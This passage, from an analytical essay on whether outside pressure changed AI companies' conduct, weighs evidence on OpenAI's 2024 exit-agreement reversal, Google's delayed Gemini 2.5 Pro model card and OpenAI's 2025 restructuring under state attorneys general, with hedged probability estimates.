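The main evidence on the other side is a message to employees from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, which Vox obtained. Kwon acknowledged that the provision threatening people's equity had existed since 2019, and he took the blame for how long it had lasted, but he wrote that "The team did catch this ~month ago". That would put the discovery in about April. If he was right, OpenAI had a prior plan for at least that provision.

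The plan may not have got far. The spokesperson who answered Piper on the Friday could easily have said that a correction was in progress but did not, although she may not have known. A representative was also still insisting on the seven-day deadline "this spring", which could have been before or after the team noticed the problem.

The signatures Vox found also bear on whether to believe the executives. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Several passages in them allowed OpenAI to take back former employees' shares or stop them from selling. Gizmodo thought this suggested that he did know, but it is weak evidence, because chief executives sign long legal documents without reading every clause. Kwon's signature is harder to explain, because it was on a separation letter that plainly stated that leavers had to sign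 a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. He could still have forgotten the sentence or never taken it in, but he is also the source for the claim that the team had only just noticed the problem.

Reasonable people could differ on whether OpenAI would have dropped the threat to equity within a year anyway, because the answer depends heavily on how much they trust Kwon's claim that a fix was under way. Laplace's rule for events that have not yet happened gives a one in seven chance (14%) that a company which kept a term for five years will drop it in the sixth. If executives would claim that a fix was under way 90% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was not, Kwon's message raises the 14% to 43%. Someone who distrusts him because of the signatures might raise the 20% to 50%, which lowers the result to 23%. Someone who thinks colleagues would have exposed a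 false claim might lower the 20% to 5%, which raises the result to 75%. These inputs are guesses, so the results are only rough estimates.

There is no such disagreement about the people who had already signed. Kwon's message and Altman's apology concerned the equity provision, and neither man claimed that OpenAI had been planning to free former employees to criticise it. Altman had good reason to mention such a plan on the Saturday, when he was trying to repair the damage. Four days later, while Vox was asking about the leaked documents, the company announced a general release for former employees.

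The other explanations account for less of the decision. That week OpenAI was also dealing with the two resignations and a complaint from the actress Scarlett Johansson that one of ChatGPT's voices resembled hers, which may have made executives more eager to end at least one of the disputes. Legal risk is more plausible, because an employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual". But when a former employee challenged the terms in private, OpenAI changed its threat and kept the agreement.

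### Reporters, former employees or current staff?

Former employees had resisted before May 2024, but this alone did not get the terms withdrawn. Kokotajlo refused to sign and, as he understood it, lost his equity. The man who consulted a lawyer received a different threat. Still, former employees gave Vox documents and described what had happened to them, and without their help there might have been no story. Challenges from departing employees may also have led OpenAI's team to notice the provision in April, in which case part of OpenAI's prior plan would itself have been a response to pressure.

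Current staff learned of the exit terms from the first report, and only then became angry. Sources told Vox that the report had caused a "firestorm" inside the company, and Bloomberg reported that employees had been raising concerns ever since. Staff had a lot of leverage. Six months earlier, the board had fired Altman, staff had protested, and he had arranged to take most of them to Microsoft before the board reinstated him. OpenAI could hardly risk having the same people doubt that their pay was theirs to keep.

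The order of the concessions is weak evidence of which group mattered more. OpenAI's first two statements protected vested equity, in which current employees had a personal stake. It released former employees from their agreements later, when a reporter was about to publish their documents. This order is consistent with staff anger driving the promise on equity and the prospect of more bad coverage driving the release. But both groups wanted both changes, and the company responded to both groups at once.

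The second report includes OpenAI's statement, so OpenAI had decided on the release by the time the article was finished. Publication therefore cannot have caused the decision, although Vox's questions beforehand could have.

The reporting was very likely (about 90%) necessary for what happened that week, because most of the staff knew about the agreements only through it. The public evidence cannot show whether the reporting would have worked on a company whose staff did not care. Answering that would require private messages among the executives from 17 to 22 May.

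### What happened to the concession afterwards

The May memo did not settle who could sell shares. Vox had pointed out that OpenAI could keep its promise never to cancel equity and still make someone's equity nearly worthless by barring them from tender offers. Vox called on the company to promise not to bar people for criticising it or refusing to sign. In June, CNBC (2024) reported that former employees had usually had to wait months longer than current staff to sell, and that they worried about OpenAI's control over their shares.

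OpenAI gave way on 24 June, saying it would let former employees take part in the annual tender offers on equal terms, even if they worked for competitors, and would not enforce clauses forcing people to sell their equity back, according to Newsio (2024). Current staff kept priority only when sellers offered more shares than investors wanted. Fortune (2024) confirmed in December that the looser rules applied to that winter's sale.

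The June change also casts doubt on OpenAI's account of May. The company had told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, but a month later it promised to stop excluding those who had joined competitors.

The complaint to regulators and the letters from members of Congress came too late to have caused the May release. In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They asked about the company's "prior NDAs" and requested a review of its efforts to fix them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure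 agreements* (2024). Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman about the agreements in August, and the Democrats Warren and Trahan also sent a letter. None of this is evidence that OpenAI enforced the old terms after May, because the whistleblowers' complaint was about the earlier agreements.

In October OpenAI (2024) published a three-page policy on raising concerns, which confirmed that staff could report to the SEC and other agencies. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns for such policies to be public, linked the publication to the row over non-disparagement and noted that no other leading AI company had yet published one. The row and the whistleblowers' complaint probably both contributed, but their effects are hard to separate. Critics should not claim credit for the anonymous reporting line,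 which OpenAI (2026) dates to April 2024, before the first report.

OpenAI replaced the policy in January 2026 with a 13-page version. AIWI judged that the new text fully or partly met eight of the 13 recommendations it had sent the company. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, much as it had said in May 2024 that it was already changing its exit papers. California had also passed a law protecting AI whistleblowers, which the new policy mentions. AIWI may plausibly have influenced the content, but there is no strong evidence that it caused the revision.

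Under the 2026 policy, staff may go to the authorities without telling the company first, but leaking confidential information to the media counts as misconduct. Former employees must still keep trade secrets. The policy has no section on exit terms, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the May 2024 promise.

A dispute in October 2026 gives some evidence on whether the old terms came back. OpenAI had just fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They alleged that it had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied that speaking out had played any part in the firings. The company did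 not claim that they were obliged to stay silent. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also quoted two other former employees who were openly criticising the company.

This is what one would expect if the old terms were gone, but Kokotajlo could also speak freely in 2024, because he had refused to sign. The new terms could be secret too, though that is less likely than before 2024, since people leaving OpenAI now know what to look for and reporters know what to ask. OpenAI has probably not brought back the old terms as a standard condition of leaving (about 85%).

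A release from non-disparagement protects only people who have left the company. Before OpenAI dismissed him, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what it did and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. If he is right about why he lost his job, OpenAI has found another way to penalize criticism, but if OpenAI is right, the firings are unrelated to the 2024 concession.

### How much did the pressure win?

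Pressure very likely (about 90%) led OpenAI to release former employees from their non-disparagement obligations, meaning that OpenAI would not have done so within the following year without it. Pressure also probably (about 75%) led OpenAI to remove non-disparagement clauses from the papers given to new leavers, though the company might have removed them anyway in a wider revision. Because of Kwon's message, the chance that pressure ended the threat to vested equity is close to 50%.

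The reporting on the exit agreements is almost certainly (about 95%) why OpenAI acted when it did, in May. If the company was going to drop the equity threat anyway, the reporting brought that forward, perhaps by only a few weeks.

Continued pressure very likely (about 90%) made OpenAI's concession larger, from a promise about equity on 18 May to a general release on 22 May. It probably (about 80%) also led OpenAI to grant equal access to share sales in June. OpenAI had not offered this in May, and the change followed specific public criticism.

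## Did criticism get Google to publish the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable AI model at the time, on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about its safety tests. Reporters and policy experts complained, and a short model card appeared 22 days after the release. The campaign group PauseAI wrote in *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) that Google had published the card "under pressure". Like OpenAI a year earlier, Google had said it was already working on what its critics wanted. Google's claim is easier to believe than OpenAI's because, a week before Fortune ran its first critical article, Google told the magazine that documents were on the way.

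### What Google had promised

Google had made several voluntary promises about safety reports. At the White House in July 2023, it and other leading companies promised to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quoted what the reports should contain:

- the safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities where a company can responsibly disclose them
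- any limitations serious enough to affect how people should use the model
- the model's effects on risks to society, such as bias
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" (commitment I), and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing those risks (commitment VIII). They also agreed to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

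The White House promise has no deadline, so a company that publishes two months after release can argue that it kept its word. Seoul's commitment I sets a deadline for testing but not for publication. Whether a late card broke either promise therefore depends on how one reads them. Most people would assume that a promised safety report comes out in time to be useful, around when the public starts using the model.

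Commitment VIII is a firmer basis for complaint than commitment I, because a company that declines to answer questions about the role of outsiders isn't explaining it. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* likewise accuses Google of breaking the spirit of commitment I but explicitly breaking commitment VIII. Google has denied breaking any of its promises.

### From the release to the full report

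Google labelled the new model "experimental" but offered it to all free users within days. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer Fortune's question about whether British or American government testers had examined the model.

The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, gave TechCrunch a fuller explanation, which TIME later summarised. She said Google used experimental releases to collect feedback and would publish a card at the "production launch". Google still had not published the card when Fortune's article came out on 9 April.

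The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), is dated 16 April and has seven numbered pages. Google said it had run tests before release under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on the most severe dangers, but it gave no results from them. It did not mention outside testers. It promised a technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon".

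Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called this "meager documentation". He suspected that Google had either not finished its safety testing or adopted a new policy of holding back results until every user had the model. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) report that a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

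On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included the missing results and mentioned outside testers without naming them. In an edition updated on 9 May, Google reported that the model had not reached any of its critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. But it had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and Google was preparing to test more often. The public learned of these results about five weeks after the model's release.

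Accounts differ on when the longer technical report came out. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, put it in late June, "months after the full version was released", while PauseAI's timeline gives a range of April to June. According to Google's 9 May card, the report was still to come and the 2.5 models were not yet generally available. By 26 June, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) referred readers to the report. The report therefore appeared between those dates, at most seven weeks after general release.

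### What the parliamentarians' letter could have caused

PauseAI protested outside the London headquarters of Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, on 30 June. On 29 August, PauseAI's British branch released an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the division's chief executive, after its volunteers had emailed their members of parliament asking them to sign. The press counted 60 signatories. The page for PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including peers, bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

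Google published both versions of the model card and the technical report before either the protest or the letter. Neither event could have led Google to publish them unless someone there expected it, and there is no sign that anyone did.

The signatories did not ask for the card. They asked Google DeepMind to:

1. define "deployment" so that it covers any model the public can use
2. publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models
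3. state, for each model, which government agencies and independent testers took part, and when

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and other outside testers check its models. It did not offer a new definition or a timeline. But it told TIME that the outside testers included three companies, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the Institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

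This was a small concession on the third request. Google did not answer Fortune's question about government testers in April, and according to PauseAI none of the reports it published up to June named a tester. Google named its testers when TIME, which had the letter before publication, asked for a response. The letter and TIME's questions about it very likely (about 85%) caused the disclosure, since Google had passed up several earlier chances to make it. The admission about the Institute is also credible because it was awkward for Google, giving critics evidence that the company had released the model before the British government's testers could examine it.

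### Planned all along, or hastened?

The criticism that could have affected the card came from reporters and policy experts in the first half of April. Google says it published the card when it had always planned to, while its critics think their criticism got the card published sooner and made it longer.

Google would almost certainly (about 95%) have published some safety document on the model within a year without any criticism. It had produced cards for Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, and it delivered the technical report it had promised. Its explanation about experimental releases also fits its handling of Gemini 2.0 Pro, which it released only as an experimental model and which does not appear in its list of cards. Gemini 2.5 Pro was heading for general release, so on Google's stated policy it would have received a card.

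The timing is harder to judge because Doshi tied the card to the production launch, and it is unclear which stage she meant. If she meant general availability, which had not happened by 9 May, the card came out at least 23 days, and perhaps as much as ten weeks, ahead of Google's own timetable, which would suggest hurry. If she meant the "preview" stage, which the model had reached by 16 April, the card was roughly on time. The card's thinness is another, weaker sign of hurry, because a company that picks its own date usually waits until the document is complete. However, Google may have planned to publish the dangerous-capability results separately.

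A three-week delay could also have ended without a campaign. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same interval as at Google. So an analyst might start with only a 25% probability that the card would have come later without the criticism. She might then judge that Google was 2.5 times as likely to publish ahead of Doshi's timetable if criticism hastened the card than if it didn't, and 1.4 times as likely to publish an unfinished card. Together these ratios would raise her estimate to 54%. A sceptic who starts at 10% would end at 28%, and someone who starts at 40% would end at 70%. The ratios are guesses, and the most one can fairly say is that the chance is about even.

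OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models, with a technical safety report, on the date shown on Google's card. Google may have published the card to avoid an unflattering comparison, though it would have had little time to react unless it knew OpenAI's release date in advance.

Criticism probably did not cause Google to add the results on 28 April. On 16 April, the day before Fortune reported Bankston's complaint, Google had already promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". By 9 May it had removed that promise from the opening of the card, presumably because the new section fulfilled it. Twelve days is also a short time to write up ten extra pages on biology, hacking and deception from scratch. The promise could, however, have been a response to Fortune's article of 9 April, so there is perhaps a 20% chance that without the criticism the results would not have been public by the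 summer.

The longer card mentions outside testers, but probably not in answer to Fortune's question. In the 9 May edition, the mention comes in a passage explaining that Google was reporting only its internal tests on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that outside testers covered chemistry, which Google's own open-ended assessments did not. A company trying to satisfy its critics would probably have named the testers or said whether they included a government.

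A few internal records would settle most of this. If Google planned the date, a launch calendar or draft card from before 2 April should show a mid-April target. If reporters hurried it, messages from the following two weeks should show someone moving the date forward or cutting sections to meet it. The dates of the test results matter too. If Google had the results by 25 March, as the first card implies, then only writing and approval held up publication, and criticism could have sped up both. If Bankston was right and the tests were still running, criticism could not have produced the results much sooner, and the 28 April update may just mark when Google finished.

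### Was Google an odd target?

Some people who follow AI safety closely thought the letter was aimed at the wrong company. They argued that Google was at worst the third-best company at publishing its test results, and that Meta and xAI were far worse. They also doubted that the day of public release was the right deadline, because they thought most of the danger comes from models that a company uses internally, and that this deadline could push safety staff to rush their tests.

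Google did disclose more than several rivals. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety documents from July, the 17-page card had eight pages on the most serious risks, though only half a page on outside evaluations. Three other releases from the same year show what Google's competitors did:

- OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, which came out in April. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its own reasoning models scored higher on many tests. This argument relies on the limited scope of the White House promise.
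- Meta published a card for Llama 4 in April that was about as long and as detailed as Google's first one. Experts criticised it too, and in late August Nolan was still describing it as brief.
- xAI, Elon Musk's company and another signatory of the Seoul commitments, released Grok 4 in July. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, yet TIME wrote on 29 August that the company had not released any safety report. TIME may have missed the card, or xAI may have posted it after the date printed on it. In the card, xAI reported that the model's biology capabilities significantly exceeded those of human experts.

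OpenAI and Meta faced similar complaints from some of the same people in the same weeks, and neither appears to have conceded anything by the end of August. Google, which had already said it would publish more, did so within a fortnight. This is weak evidence because it covers so few companies, but it fits the view that Google's plans mattered more than the complaints did.

Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too and had focused on Google because it was close by. Defenders of the letter added that Google had a good reputation for safety, so few people knew about its lapse, and that their main complaint was the lack of outside testing before release. Both points are reasonable, and British parliamentarians do have more influence over a company with its AI headquarters in London than over one in California. But the objection is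 also reasonable, because pressing a company that already publishes most of what it promised can win only a little more, while a full report on GPT-4.1 would have given the public information that OpenAI had decided not to release.

### Later Gemini releases

If the criticism changed Google's practices, its later model cards should have come out on time and named the outside testers. The table covers the most capable Gemini models released since the criticism.

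| Model | First available | Model card | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Not mentioned at first, then mentioned without names from 28 April |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | No names confirmed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | Not named at release; Google named three in December |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | No names confirmed |
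| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, to selected cybersecurity partners only | 13 October 2026 at the latest | Sections on independent testing in a separate safety report |

The card dates after the first row come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which gives the date each card was last updated. For the three middle models, that is also the model's release date, so the card must have been published by then. Argon's card may have had an earlier version.

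Google therefore seems to have stopped releasing its leading models to the public weeks before publishing their cards. Deep Think's card appeared four weeks before the parliamentarians' letter, so the letter did not start the new pattern, though the criticism in spring might have. But Google may have published Gemini 2.5 Pro's card late only because the model was labelled experimental. It may also be following rivals, which often publish on the day of release, or responding to new laws that have begun to require some disclosure. There is perhaps a one-in-three chance that criticism is the main reason the cards are now on time. A better test would be whether Google promptly publishes a card for another widely available model it calls experimental, since the letter asked it to stop making an exception for such models.

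Google was slower to name its testers. Zvi's newsletter, thezvi, carried a complaint that Google had published safety results alongside Gemini 3 Pro but had not said which institutions tested it. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google promised more information than in earlier cards, but this meant information about training data, distribution and intended uses. Three weeks later, in a post about its partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind (2025) listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the experts who test its models, including Gemini 3. It had given TIME the same three names in August. The letter probably made this second disclosure easier, since Google had little reason to withhold names it had already released, but Google still had not specified who tested which model and when.

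Argon is harder to compare. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google first gave it only to trusted cybersecurity partners because of its hacking abilities, and was taking part in a voluntary US government scheme for pre-release access. Under the letter's definition, a model is not deployed until the public can use it, so a card dated 13 October would be late only if the public got the model before then. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing, in general and for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

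The documents are also much longer. The card has 14 pages and the safety report 217, compared with seven for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, welcomed the length but found the report frustrating, because it often gave scores without enough explanation to show what they meant.

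## What kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control, and how much control did it keep?

In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to end its nonprofit's control over the business. On 5 May 2025 it said the nonprofit would stay in control, and on 28 October it completed a restructuring in which the nonprofit chooses the company's directors and can block releases it considers unsafe. Two state officials could have gone to court to stop the original plan, whereas critics of OpenAI's exit agreements and Google's late model card could do little more than embarrass the companies. That makes it harder to tell how much the campaigners contributed in this case.

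### What the nonprofit controlled before

OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they did not want a profit-seeking company such as Google to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It raised $130.5 million in donations but wanted billions for computing power, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money.

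Not For Private Gain (2025), an April open letter from a group of lawyers, academics, nonprofits and former OpenAI staff, describes the safeguards that came with the subsidiary. The nonprofit's board managed the subsidiary, whose governing agreement put the mission ahead of profit. Investors could earn only up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit would also govern any AGI that OpenAI built, and Microsoft, a key investor, would have no rights to it. In its charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

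Under the December 2024 plan, the subsidiary would have become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The new company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in it and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

### Why two state officials had a say

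*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) points out that leading AI companies all claim to work for the benefit of humanity. For OpenAI, this was also the legal purpose of a charity, so public officials could enforce it. A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who neglect its purpose, and humanity cannot sue as a group. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, therefore has its attorney general represent a charity's beneficiaries. California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere, according to the memorandum with OpenAI (California Department of Justice, 2025).

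The plan also threatened the attorneys general's authority. They could police OpenAI's business only because a charity controlled it. If the business separated from the charity, only large shareholders could have enforced the new company's public purpose, and no reported case showed shareholders doing so since Delaware created such companies more than a decade earlier. The attorneys general therefore had a reason to resist the plan even if nobody had petitioned them.

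### From the plan to the settlement

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news that OpenAI planned to convert, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI published its plan eleven weeks later. A year after Jennings opened her review, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had been investigating "over the last year and a half", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). That would put the start in about April 2024, though he may have been speaking loosely.

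In February 2025 Musk, who was already suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its charitable purpose, made a takeover bid. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers to fend him off.

In April a coalition of California nonprofits petitioned Bonta to intervene. In a letter dated 17 April, Not For Private Gain asked both attorneys general to demand an explanation from OpenAI and to stop any restructuring that took control away from the nonprofit. Eighteen days later OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general.

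The reversal left unclear how much control the nonprofit would have. In a second letter, on 12 May, Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that the new plan was the same as the old one in most respects. OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would keep "control" but had not explained what that meant, and according to press reports it had not decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the company's directors. OpenAI had confirmed, however, that it would remove the profit caps. It made its case to Bonta in a letter on 15 May.

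Settling the details took until the autumn. Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, to examine the deal. OpenAI and Bonta's office signed their memorandum dated 27 October, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object either.

Campaigners count 20 conditions in the two agreements. California's memorandum has 28 numbered paragraphs, but the last seven cover matters such as which court would hear a dispute. Several of the others preserve existing arrangements. For example, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases, and the company must publish a charter that was already on OpenAI's website. The 20 conditions are therefore not all changes, but the practices OpenAI had followed by choice are now more secure because it would risk a lawsuit by dropping them.

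### Better than the plan, worse than before

The table is based mainly on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | Old structure (2019–2025) | First proposal (December 2024) | Outcome (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of safety decisions | The nonprofit's board, as part of managing the whole business | The company | The nonprofit's safety committee can demand changes or halt a release |
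| Power over directors | The nonprofit managed the business directly | The nonprofit would have only a minority shareholder's votes | The nonprofit appoints all the company's directors and can remove them; a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove some |
| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit; no rights for Microsoft | Not mentioned, so the company by default | The company can sell it; Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032 |
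| Profit caps | Yes, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Not mentioned; reportedly abolished | Abolished |
| The nonprofit's share | About 2%, as reported in 2023, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |

Compared with the December plan, the nonprofit gained control over safety, power over directors and a larger share. It gained nothing on profit caps, and its only gains on AGI come from its powers over safety and directors. Compared with the old structure, it lost in the first four rows, and whether it lost in the fifth depends on how rich OpenAI becomes.

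Suppose the old caps let investors and staff take a total of $1 trillion (an invented figure) and sent the rest to the nonprofit. If OpenAI made $1 trillion for its owners, the nonprofit would get almost nothing under the old terms and $260 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI made $3 trillion, the nonprofit would get $2 trillion under the old terms and $780 billion under the new ones. It would get the same amount under either if OpenAI made about $1.35 trillion. The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does fairly well, but much worse in the extreme success for which the founders designed the caps.

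The nonprofit's right to extra shares could narrow the gap, but by November 2025 OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the right covers or the details of the old caps. The right takes effect only if the shares gain an average of about 17% a year for 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that this would give the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution, including when its safety committee considers a release.

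The nonprofit's formal power to choose directors is strong. Shareholders can remove directors without its agreement, but only by a two-thirds majority, and no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share has one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to be in favour of removal. Microsoft received 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), so no removal could succeed if both opposed it.

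The nonprofit's right to appoint directors comes from a special type of share called Class N. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the nonprofit could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. But without ordinary shares it could not block removals, so the other shareholders could dismiss up to a third of its appointees each year. The nonprofit could replace them with like-minded people, but it would be in conflict with the other shareholders every year.

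A bigger weakness is that the nonprofit could give this power away. Under California's memorandum, the nonprofit's control lasts only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change that would end its right to appoint directors, but it does not need his permission, so he would have to sue if he objected. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. Nonprofit control therefore depends on people who owe duties to both organisations and could be tempted to put the company first.

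The conditions on safety are stricter. The company's directors must decide safety and security questions by considering only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The company and the nonprofit must also sign a contract giving the safety committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on these questions. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all the directors' meetings and must receive the same information. The requirement to consider only the mission does not cover other decisions in which profit and the public interest may conflict, such as what OpenAI lobbies for. A September 2024 board resolution lists all the committee's powers, but it was still not public when the restructuring took effect.

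Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever "imposing its values on the for-profit", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The board's firing of Altman in November 2023, which was soon reversed, could be evidence for or against this view. If Weissman is right, using the old structure as a baseline overstates the control the nonprofit lost, because it was not using those powers.

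In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast recorded a week after the settlement, the host relayed a listener's suggestion that the new arrangement might even be an improvement, because people might take a narrow, explicit power over safety more seriously than a broad one that everyone ignored. The guest, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote the Not For Private Gain letters, thought this was reasonable. He said the outcome was certainly better than the December plan, harder to call a great deal compared with the previous arrangement, and bad compared with what OpenAI should have been. The attorneys general have less legal authority over the business than before, because the nonprofit controls less of it, but they may supervise it more closely in practice, since they now have specific terms to enforce and a right to regular meetings.

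### Who changed OpenAI's mind?

The attorneys general have the strongest claim to having kept the nonprofit in control. They could sue, OpenAI needed them not to, and both sides agree that their talks came before the reversal. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both sides look good in this account, so neither is a neutral source. The October documents are better evidence because OpenAI accepted their conditions in return for the officials' agreement not to object, and it had publicly offered few of those conditions in May.

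Without pressure from the attorneys general, OpenAI very likely (about 90%) would not have bound itself to put the mission ahead of profit in safety decisions or to keep the safety committee at the nonprofit. It could have kept the committee there for its own reasons, but it had little reason to make that legally enforceable. OpenAI probably (about 75%) would also have ended the nonprofit's power to choose the company's directors, but this is less certain because Musk had given the board a separate reason to keep that power.

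#### Musk's bid and lawsuit

In February, two months before the April letters, the board was considering giving the nonprofit more votes than its stake would normally carry, which would help OpenAI fend off an unwanted buyer. So when OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control, it may have been presenting a takeover defence as a concession. Not For Private Gain similarly noted that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal to the company, the power to hire and fire would mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

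However, the takeover bid does not explain most of the October conditions. A board that fears a hostile buyer has no obvious need for yearly public reports or a safety committee that can halt releases. The bid also came four months after Jennings opened her review, so the board may have had both problems in mind when it considered special voting powers. Musk probably (about 65%) made it easier for OpenAI to leave the choice of directors to the nonprofit, but it is unlikely (about 15%) that the company would have gone through with the December plan if he had done nothing. His bid may also have helped the nonprofit get a larger stake, because an outside offer makes it harder to put a low price on a charity's assets.

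Musk's lawsuit went to trial in 2026, but the jury decided it on the time limit for bringing such claims, so the verdict is no evidence about why OpenAI changed its plan. The lawsuit could still have influenced OpenAI in 2025, when the outcome was unknown. The most useful testimony would be a director's sworn account of the weeks before 5 May, especially what OpenAI's lawyers expected the attorneys general to do. If the lawyers had advised that Jennings would sue, the letters and the takeover bid would matter much less. The attorneys general would deserve less credit for the choice of directors if the board had already settled on special voting shares in February.

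#### The campaigners

Bracy's claim that campaigners got California to intervene is doubtful if it refers to the April petition. Bonta says his investigation was under way long before then, and Jennings says news of OpenAI's plans prompted her review. Campaigners may have approached either office earlier, but the petition and the April letter came too late to have started the reviews.

Public advocacy could still have affected how the reviews ended. According to the podcast's summary of Whitmer's argument, it gave the attorneys general the "wind at their back" to challenge a rich opponent. He said he did not know whether, without it, they would have given each issue the same prominence or pushed back as confidently. His argument is plausible because both states elect their attorneys general. Approving a deal after former employees and dozens of local charities have objected could hurt an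 official politically, whereas approving one that nobody has noticed would not. Whitmer has a stake in the answer because he runs an organisation that lobbied both offices, though he is frank about how far the outcome fell short.

The timing slightly supports the view that the campaigners influenced the decision. If the petition and letter caused the reversal, it would probably have come within weeks, whereas the talks alone could have produced it at any point in a much longer period. But campaigners tend to write when they think a decision is near, so the 18-day gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Because Jennings had already been reviewing the plan for six months, an analyst might start with a 15% probability that OpenAI's May reversal would not have happened without the campaigners. Treating the timing as twice as likely if they were necessary as if they were not would raise that probability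 to 26%.

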